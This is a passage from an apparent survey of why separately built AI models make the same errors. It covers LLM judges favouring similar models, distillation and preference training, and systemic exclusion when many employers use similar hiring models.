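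*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. The method presents models with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The method misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, false claims made up as much as 37% of what two models both accepted, and contradictions alone proved a share of at least 11%.

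### Models that mark other models' work

Shared errors have a direct cost when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested this by choosing the most accurate model from each company as a judge and using its answers as the answer key. A model's score is then the share of questions on which it agrees with the judge. Compared with its true accuracy, it gains whenever both choose the same wrong answer and loses whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

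inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model gets right.

Suppose a judge model gets 85 out of 100 questions right and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 3 that the judge gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 7 others. The judge will give it a score of 64. A stronger model that gets 90 right might include 8 that the judge gets wrong and share 5 wrong answers with the judge, for a score of 87. The judge's scores would then put the two models 23 points apart, when the true gap is 30.

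Kim and colleagues found that every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. If models never shared wrong answers, a judge that grades other models against its own answers could not overrate any of them.

Models acting as judges usually read a written answer and decide whether it is right, without giving an answer of their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 other models this way on 8,707 questions. They measured each model's similarity to the judge using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

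Accuracy could explain much of that correlation, since a good model will both resemble a good judge and give better answers. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

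All nine judges were open models from 2024, and the link between similarity and higher scores was stronger for the smaller judges. The experiment doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues say that showing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

They also found that a larger model gained less from training on a smaller model's labels when the two made similar mistakes. Across 12 such pairs and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's average of 79.2%. The larger model could overtake its teacher because each had knowledge that the other lacked. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

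### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting tests don't depend on multiple-choice options or an examiner's answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

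The models' training data may have covered some of these events. Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and removed 154 questions on that basis. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. The rule misses questions whose outcome appeared in only one model's training data, but those would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

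The way Spiro calculates errors is a bigger problem. Every model's error includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of all questions resolve "yes" and two random-number generators each supply a probability anywhere between 0 and 1, their errors will correlate at 0.75. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for these figures. Spiro compares them with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 paper on crowds rather than from people answering the same questions.

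Other results in the paper are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On the same questions, the Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. So a good part of the models' error was avoidable, at least for people following events at the time.

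Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the community's forecasts later moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than their general movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

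### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these models are now two years old or more. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on the same tests, but they still tend to get the same questions wrong. Kohli tested nine models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, both from late 2025. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question on average. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 questions were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only a sixth of the test.

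To test whether hard questions explained the shared mistakes, Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among questions on which the human labellers disagreed to a similar degree, keeping the model's error rate the same. The shuffled errors correlated at 0.06 on average, compared with 0.39 for the real ones. How hard the questions are for people therefore explains little of the overlap, though some questions may be easy for people and hard for every language model.

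Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, a few wrong answers in the key would change the comparison substantially. Grading errors are also a real possibility. An earlier version of Chen's automatic grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points because the model's answers were wordy, and Chen re-marked everything after finding the fault.

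Results on other tasks are mixed. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, found that where Claude Opus 4.7 matched people poorly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did too. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of 500 everyday calculations, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the other four models.

It is harder to tell whether errors are still becoming more alike as models improve. The evidence that they are comes mainly from 2024 models, and the newer signs concern choices with no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models from 11 companies which sentences in 120 web documents mattered most. On a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each chose 14 and had 8.7 in common. Two human readers who had highlighted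 the same document for their own purposes had 4.1 in common.

Some overlap is inevitable because both models and people favour sentences in certain positions. After subtracting it, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the remaining overlap was 5.6% of the chosen sentences for two models from 2024 and 17.8% for two from 2026. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as people did. The newer models in the sample also tended to be larger, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of age and size.

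*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a similar but incomplete convergence. When OpenAI and Google models scored the same texts for qualities such as evasiveness, the September 2026 versions agreed more than their predecessors had, but their scores still correlated at only 0.61. More agreement could mean that both companies' models are improving, so neither result establishes that their mistakes are converging.

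### How much a different company helps

Models from different companies make fewer of the same errors than models from the same company, but the difference is often very small. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on a mixture of tests. On one harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any difference between same-company and different-company pairs on their estimation problems. With the influence of extreme values reduced, two models' average errors on each question correlated at roughly 0.65.

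Gorbett and colleagues asked what such a reduction is worth to someone using one model to check another. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than from the models' written answers. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.26 that rises to 8.2%, and with 0.36 it rises to 9.8%.

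The measured benefit was even smaller than in this example. The share of false claims that got past both models was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of probe, mixing families again lowered the correlation, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, because a lower correlation does not help if the replacement model makes more errors. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families.

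A buyer could instead look at how differently two models behave. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, since answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers had less structure in common also chose the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated tests, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22, but it appeared on all ten tests. A buyer could use this measure to look for pairs less likely to share mistakes without needing an answer key.

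## What makes separately built models err alike

A buyer who knew why models share errors could look for two models that don't have those causes in common. Models may share errors because their developers used the same text, trained one model on another's answers, tuned them towards the same kind of answer, or used the same training method. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because models that have one in common usually have several. The regression by Kim and colleagues, which linked shared errors to a common developer, architecture and size, has this weakness. A better test changes one ingredient, keeps the rest fixed, and counts how often the resulting models make the same mistakes. Few studies of language models do all three. Many measure something close to shared errors, such as similar wording, so what they imply about shared errors is partly guesswork.

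### The same text

If a false claim is common in a body of text, models trained on that text will tend to repeat it. If the text hardly mentions a rare disease, every model trained on it will probably also be bad at recognising that disease. This is the simplest version of the component-sharing hypothesis. Some overlap in training text is hard to avoid. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned partly from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

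Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly tested the effect of overlap in training data. They trained pairs of small models, including image classifiers and text generators, on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and amount of data. They then compared the models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes between the input and the answer. Two networks score as similar if they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Similarity rose with overlap in nearly every case.

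In a second experiment, both networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but the overlap between their labels varied. One might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn shape, digit and colour. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the networks became, so the task matters as well as the data. This fits one proposed explanation for shared errors, that models converge on similar representations as they learn more of the same tasks.

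Neither experiment counted errors, and two networks can represent pictures in similar ways but draw the line between categories in different places. Gorbett and colleagues come closer to linking similar representations with shared errors. They trained probes to classify labelled claims from the models' internal activity, and the probes' errors correlated at 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. The similarity therefore seems to extend beyond phrasing to internal activity, although training the probes on labelled claims may itself have aligned some of their mistakes.

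Models may make the same errors even if they share no training documents. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data developed similar representations. If that holds for text, licensing a private archive will not keep a company's model from learning a misconception held by the people who wrote the archive.

### Another model's answers

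Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated, including any mistakes in it. Two companies that use the same teacher could therefore sell models with the same faults.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained several teacher models to leave the last of eight items off a list about 20% of the time. The student models almost never made this mistake beforehand, but after training on the teachers' text, they made it about as often as the teachers did, in all four model families tested.

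In a newer form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each word. Whether the mistake spread then depended on the scoring formula. With a formula called forward KL, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points in 42 training steps. With reverse KL, which several recent developers have used, it rose by less than 0.05 points. If p is the student's probability of making the mistake, q is the teacher's, and η is the size of a training step, the two formulas push the student's log-odds of making the mistake by roughly

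forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. For a teacher at 20% and a student at 0.07%, the pushes are 0.4η and 0.008η. The extra factor p makes the second one tiny, because a student that almost never makes the mistake gives the teacher almost nothing to score. The formulas predict which method spreads the mistake but not how quickly it spreads.

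Reverse KL delayed the mistake but did not reliably prevent it. With five times as many training steps, three of eight students in one family came to make it as often as the teacher did. Students in that family that started out making the mistake in 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. In that family, the mistake also did not appear when the student always gave its most probable answer, so a company that tested its model that way would have missed it.

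This is good evidence that distillation passes on faults, but it does not quite show that students fail on the same cases. Because the teachers dropped items at random, two students of one teacher might each cut short a fifth of their lists but both fail on the same list only 4% of the time, as independent models would. Their errors would still be correlated across a mixture of tasks, since only lists trigger the fault. A false belief learned from a teacher would probably do more harm, because the students would answer the same questions wrongly each time.

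*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that 20 student models trained on the same teacher model's answers gave responses that closely resembled the teacher's and one another's. However, all 20 started from identical weights, and the study compared the content of their responses, not their mistakes. Students from different companies would probably be less alike.

Real distillation is harder to detect because companies rarely disclose it. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of it in the optional steps that models take when using software tools, such as checking a booking before cancelling it. As a test, the researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was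 not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Among 18 commercial and open models, the "thinking" version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost as high as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 83.0%.

Yang and colleagues think Kimi-K2 may have inherited Claude's habits, but they have no direct evidence of distillation. The resemblance is also less clear on tasks that both models failed, which matter most for shared errors. On tasks that both models in a pair completed, Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude on 66% of optional tool choices and with GPT-5 on 14%. On tasks that both models in a pair failed, it agreed with Claude on 36% and with GPT-5 on 39%.

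*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that most of the models tested show high degrees of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. One of its two measures is how similar the models' responses are. That measure alone can't identify distillation, because training on the same text could also make responses similar.

### Answers that people prefer

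Most language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and preference training tunes it towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more probable. If raters everywhere like the same sort of answer, preference training could make separately built models more similar.

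Begin and colleagues argue that preference training is the main reason their artificial betting markets did so badly. The correlation between runs of the same model averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At the average, ten traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. These runs took place outside the market, so traders following one another can't explain the correlation. Inside the market, where traders took turns to bet and could see the current price, Llama's correlation was only somewhat higher, at 0.70.

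Part of the drop to 0.40 between different families comes from randomness in each model's answers rather than from differences between the families. The same randomness keeps the correlation between two runs of one model at 0.68 instead of 1. Dividing 0.40 by 0.68 roughly removes this effect and gives 0.59. By that estimate, changing family removes about two-fifths of the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies.

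To test the role of preference training, Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after DPO:

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 tuned at Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

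The Princeton model was barely better than guessing before DPO, so its low starting correlation may be mostly noise. The Tülu results are more convincing. A further round of reinforcement learning on the smaller Tülu model raised the correlation by only 0.03.

These correlations are between repeated runs of one model, so they could rise just because the model became more consistent. Suppose a model favours the right answer on 65 of 100 questions and the wrong one on the other 35, and gives its favoured answer 90% of the time. The errors of two runs will correlate at 0.62. If training raises that 90% to 95%, the model still favours the same answers and its accuracy rises only from 62% to 63.5%, but the correlation rises to 0.80. The smaller Tülu model changed in much this way. The larger one became ten points more accurate, so DPO must have changed more than its consistency.

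Greater consistency makes copies of one model answer more alike, but it raises the correlation between two different models only to the extent that they already favour the same wrong answers. Begin and colleagues did not compare different models before and after DPO, so their experiment is strong evidence about copies but weak evidence about separately built models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a test closer to the second question. The researchers gave three models from different developers two styles of prompt each, and had the resulting six judges compare pairs of responses. They then tuned each model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and repeated the test. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, and the direction of the change depended on which models were in the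 group, so the result doesn't show that preference training makes models more independent. It also doesn't support the idea that preference training explains the much higher correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges.

Studies of similarity in what models write, rather than in their errors, differ on which training stage produces it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that a model's answers to one prompt already read like paraphrases of one another after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages made them only slightly more similar. Fine-tuning might cause this similarity, or it might expose a pattern already present in the pretrained model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages. Their answers kept growing closer in meaning during preference training, while some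 differences in form, such as the use of headings, increased.

The effect also varies greatly between models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 questions. It classed the answers as homogenised on 28.5% of questions for Qwen3-14B but only 1.0% for Mistral-7B, the same rate as for the Qwen model before tuning. So the details of the tuning, or the underlying model, seem to matter more than whether a developer tuned the model at all.

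### Prompts and randomness

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) tested whether users could restore the variety that tuning may remove from a model's answers, using reviews of 742 books. The average tone of readers' reviews ranged from very negative to very positive across the books. Reviews by a tuned Llama 2 model were overwhelmingly positive, even for books that readers disliked. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely, and let the models choose from a larger pool of words. They then asked for reviews in the style of ten different people. None of these changes came close to restoring the variety of the human reviews.

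Researchers suspected that preference training narrows the range of models' outputs, but they measured variety rather than error. A narrow range is not always a fault. For example, GPT-4's solutions to programming problems used fewer different algorithms than people's, but models' solutions also tended to be correct and efficient.

Begin and colleagues had more success reducing shared errors. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Randomness lowers the correlation by scattering a model's answers around its usual one, but it doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. Roles might do more, but market accuracy rose only from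 70.4% to 73.2%, which is within the margin of error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges with different prompt styles shared just as many errors as judges with the same style.

### A different way of training

The best-known test of training methods predates today's language models. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers with ResNet-50. Some differed from it only in their random starting weights. Others had different training settings, a different architecture, a different objective (what the training rewards), or a different and usually much larger dataset. Most of the analysis included only models with 74–78% accuracy, so that differences in ability would not distort the results. The number of pictures that exactly one model in a pair got right was lowest when only the starting weights differed. It was higher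 for different training settings, then architectures, then objectives, and highest for different datasets.

The most different model was ALIGN, which learned by matching pictures to text instead of predicting labels. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of pictures and ALIGN on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. If the pair is always right when both models are and never right when both are wrong, its accuracy is

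a + cd,

where a is the share of pictures that both get right, d is the share that only one gets right, and c is how often the pair then adopts the right answer. The average accuracy of the two models is a + d/2, so the gain from combining them is (c − ½)d. Here the gain over the average is 7.4 points. Since c cannot exceed 1, at least 14.8% of the pictures must have divided the two models.

Even a much less accurate model could improve a combination if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% raised accuracy to 77.7%. CLIP, which learned from pictures and text, was better than ResNet-50 at recognising man-made objects but worse at natural ones.

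The models with the most different errors usually differed in both training objective and data, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Only two models had a different objective but the same data. The categories also overlap, because a new architecture often needs new training settings, so each category may include changes from the ones before it.

Evidence from language models suggests that training data matters less. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 small models trained for the study and found that their safety failures correlated at 0.98 between models from one pretraining run, 0.81 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 between runs on different data. The contrast with the image results may be smaller than it looks, because all 150 models had the same objective and nearly the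 same later training, whereas ALIGN differed from ResNet-50 in almost everything.

### Which differences reduce shared errors most

The table ranks the differences from most to least effective. The ranking is tentative, and the figures can't be compared directly because they come from different tasks and measures.

| What differs | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, together with data | Image models had the least similar errors; two with about 76% accuracy reached 83.4% together (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues) | The two changes are hard to separate, and there is no matching test on language models |
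| Architecture | Image models' errors differed more than with new settings or starting weights (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues) | For language models, only a regression on finished models |
| Seed of a whole pretraining run | Correlation of 0.81, against 0.98 within one run (Chang and colleagues) | Small models and safety failures only; for image models this was the weakest change |
| Data alone | A further fall from 0.81 to 0.78 (Chang and colleagues) | Other data might differ more than the 25 mixtures tested |
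| Prompt | From 0.60 to 0.44 with assigned roles (Begin and colleagues); no effect from prompt style (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Much of the fall may be added randomness |
| Fine-tuning | From 0.174 to 0.153 after GRPO (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*); 0.98 when only the order of the fine-tuning examples changed (Chang and colleagues) | Short training in the first case, and neither tested very different fine-tuning data |

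Switching to another model family changes several of these factors at once, so we can't tell which one caused the fall from 0.68 to 0.40 in the market study. Architecture and the pretraining seed are the hardest to rank, because large language models are so expensive to pretrain that researchers rarely train a second one just to see whether it makes different mistakes. Architecture ranks above the seed only because of the image results.

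## When every system rejects the same people

A firm can pool the answers of several models, but a job applicant faces each employer's model separately and may need only one acceptance. The applicant, like the designer of a backup, is therefore concerned with how often every system fails on the same case. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same individuals or groups get the bad outcome from every decision-maker. Its extreme case is systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker in a domain rejects the same person. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that this case needs its own measure because a first job offer usually helps a person far more than a second, while an average error rate counts the two equally.

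### Three employers

*Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 paper that proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, applies the ratio of observed to expected joint failures to any number of decision-makers:

ratio = share of people who fail everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three employers, which reject 50%, 40% and 30% of them. If the decisions are independent, the expected share rejected by all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%, or 60 people. If 150 people are rejected by all three, the ratio of observed to expected is 2.5. Each employer rejects the same number of people in either case, for a total of 1,200 rejections, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

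The ratio is hard to compare between settings because its maximum depends on the failure rates. Here it cannot exceed 5, since only the 300 people rejected by the most lenient employer can be rejected by all three. If each employer rejected 5% of applicants, the maximum would be 400. The ratio also does not account for merit. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants lacked a licence that the job required, all three employers would rightly reject them, and the ratio would be at least 3.3. Jo and colleagues raise the same objection about hard exam questions.

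*Picking on the Same Person* used the ratio to test whether shared components make outcomes more homogeneous. Sharing training data reliably did so on standard fairness benchmarks. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, because homogeneity depended on the method of adaptation. For example, a developer can retrain all of a model's weights or train only a small classifier on its output. So a shared base model isn't enough to predict that two employers' tools will reject the same applicants.

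### Products that fail together

Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems, using an earlier audit that had tested them every year from 2020 to 2022 on eleven datasets. The tasks were to recognise emotions in faces, recognise spoken commands, and judge whether a review was positive. Each task had three competing products, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

On all eleven datasets, the three products failed together more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. The table shows results for five of the datasets, with the expected rate calculated from each product's failure rate.

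| Task and dataset | Best product fails | All three fail | Expected if independent | Share of the best product's failures that both rivals repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 54% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 59% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 32% |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 53% |

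The ratio runs from 3 for film reviews to about 260 for spoken commands, even though all three products failed together on only 1% of the commands. The last column, which shows how often both alternatives fail when the best product does, is probably more useful to a customer. The chance is often about even, but it ranges from 13% to 67% across all eleven datasets. These percentages are shares of pictures, recordings and reviews, not of people. Someone can repeat a command that the software misheard, but it is harder to repeat a job application.

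The problem may not shrink much as each company improves its product. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a product's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the inputs that the product could have improved on, but on only 10% of those where it did improve. Amazon's error rate on takeaway reviews, for example, fell by 2.5 points with no net reduction in the number of reviews that all three products got wrong. Its product corrected 78 reviews that both rivals had misjudged, but began to fail on 78 others that they also misjudged. Most of the benefit went to cases that both rivals already handled correctly.

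Hard inputs explain part of this. Ten people had labelled each picture in one set of faces, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three products failed. But the products also failed together on some pictures that people found easy. Toups and colleagues calculated how much the inputs would have to vary in difficulty for that alone to explain the joint failures. In the best-fitting versions, 20–30% of inputs were two to five times harder than average, which they consider quite extreme. They could not test whether the products shared data or components, because the companies disclosed too little.

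### Second opinions

Human decision-makers can also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which were malignant. In both pairs, the two members were right or wrong on the same pictures more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger for the doctors than for the models. A second dermatologist may therefore add less protection than the doctors' separate error rates suggest.

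On pictures that both doctors diagnosed correctly, the models' joint results almost exactly matched what independence would predict. Their excess joint failures therefore came from pictures that at least one doctor got wrong, which again suggests that difficulty was part of the cause. But skin tone also affected the models' joint failures, while it had no significant effect on the doctors'. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often than expected on the lightest. Two models and two doctors are too few to support general claims about either, but a hospital that relied on the average for all patients would have overestimated how much a second model protects those with dark skin.

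*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found less exclusion in a broader test of 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but systematic exclusion with no recourse was rare, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. This offers limited reassurance because few people have 50 models to try, and unanimous rejection becomes rarer as a study includes more systems, even if any three of them overlap heavily.

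### Four million job applications

Hiring data show how much the number of attempts matters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. All 555 models in the study came from pymetrics, which trained each one to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of a client's current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The models gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study treats a score below 0.5 as a rejection. About 42% of applications scored below 0.5. Employers could still have interviewed those applicants but were unlikely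 to, since positions drew an average of 2,404 applications.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions reject more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce after accounting for each position's rejection rate.

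This probably happened partly because people could play the games only once every 330 days. In between, pymetrics reused their stored results for each new application, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits tended to produce the same outcome. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, but few people applied to more than one company that shared a model.

The study has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so some of the people with ten rejections may have been unsuited to all ten positions. To show that ordinary hiring is different, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants who heard back from no firm was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently.

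That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists deliberately made the applications equally appealing, apart from details such as name, age and club membership whose effects they wanted to study. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate employers will tend to agree about the weakest ones. The experiment removed this ordinary reason for agreement, so we can't use it to estimate how often separate employers would reject the same real people.

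A simulation gives a better idea of how applicants would have done if they had applied for other jobs. The models always give the same score to the same game results, so pymetrics could run 495 of them on 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew positions at random from a narrower set for each applicant. It contained the models that had actually assessed that person and any other model that had an applicant in common with them, 145 models on average. People needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had rejected independently.

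In a sample of 939, 0.1% is less than one person, so the exact figure of 25 is unreliable. But the simulation avoids a problem with the real records, which is that people who find a job usually stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application may be unusually unlucky or unsuited to the work.

The study also found homogeneous outcomes for groups. American regulators look for adverse impact, which occurs when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate, by more than chance would explain. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Pooling the positions hid this, because a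 low rate at one position can offset a high rate at another.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, all of which use the same model, and it correctly accepts 95% of qualified applicants. The same 50 people will get ten wrongful rejections each. If the employers instead use ten equally accurate models with independent errors, they will still make about 500 wrongful rejections, but almost certainly nobody will be rejected by all ten.

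*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that systemic exclusion raises a moral problem that an isolated mistake does not. The paper calls a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's aims. A manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces decides arbitrarily, but in the paper's view this alone doesn't usually wrong the people who miss out. When one set of criteria governs much of a job market, though, it can cut a person off from a wide range of opportunities. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion doesn't even serve the employer's interests.

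Passing standard fairness tests does not solve this problem. An algorithm could accept equal shares of every race and sex and still misjudge the same individuals each time. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity, for example by adding randomness, rather than make each decision less arbitrary. They think systemic exclusion is troubling even when the criteria are sensible, although an employer can then at least give some reason for the rejection.

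*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) explains why someone might object even to an accurate algorithm. It uses Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities, and if failing it rules a person out instead of counting slightly against them. It is legitimate if it is well justified, and accuracy is only part of that justification.

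Their main illustration is a society in which warriors receive everything of value and a test at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training and the test measured fighting ability perfectly, a child who would have made an excellent scribe could still complain that only one kind of talent leads anywhere. Jain and colleagues conclude that making bottlenecks less severe should take priority over making them more legitimate.

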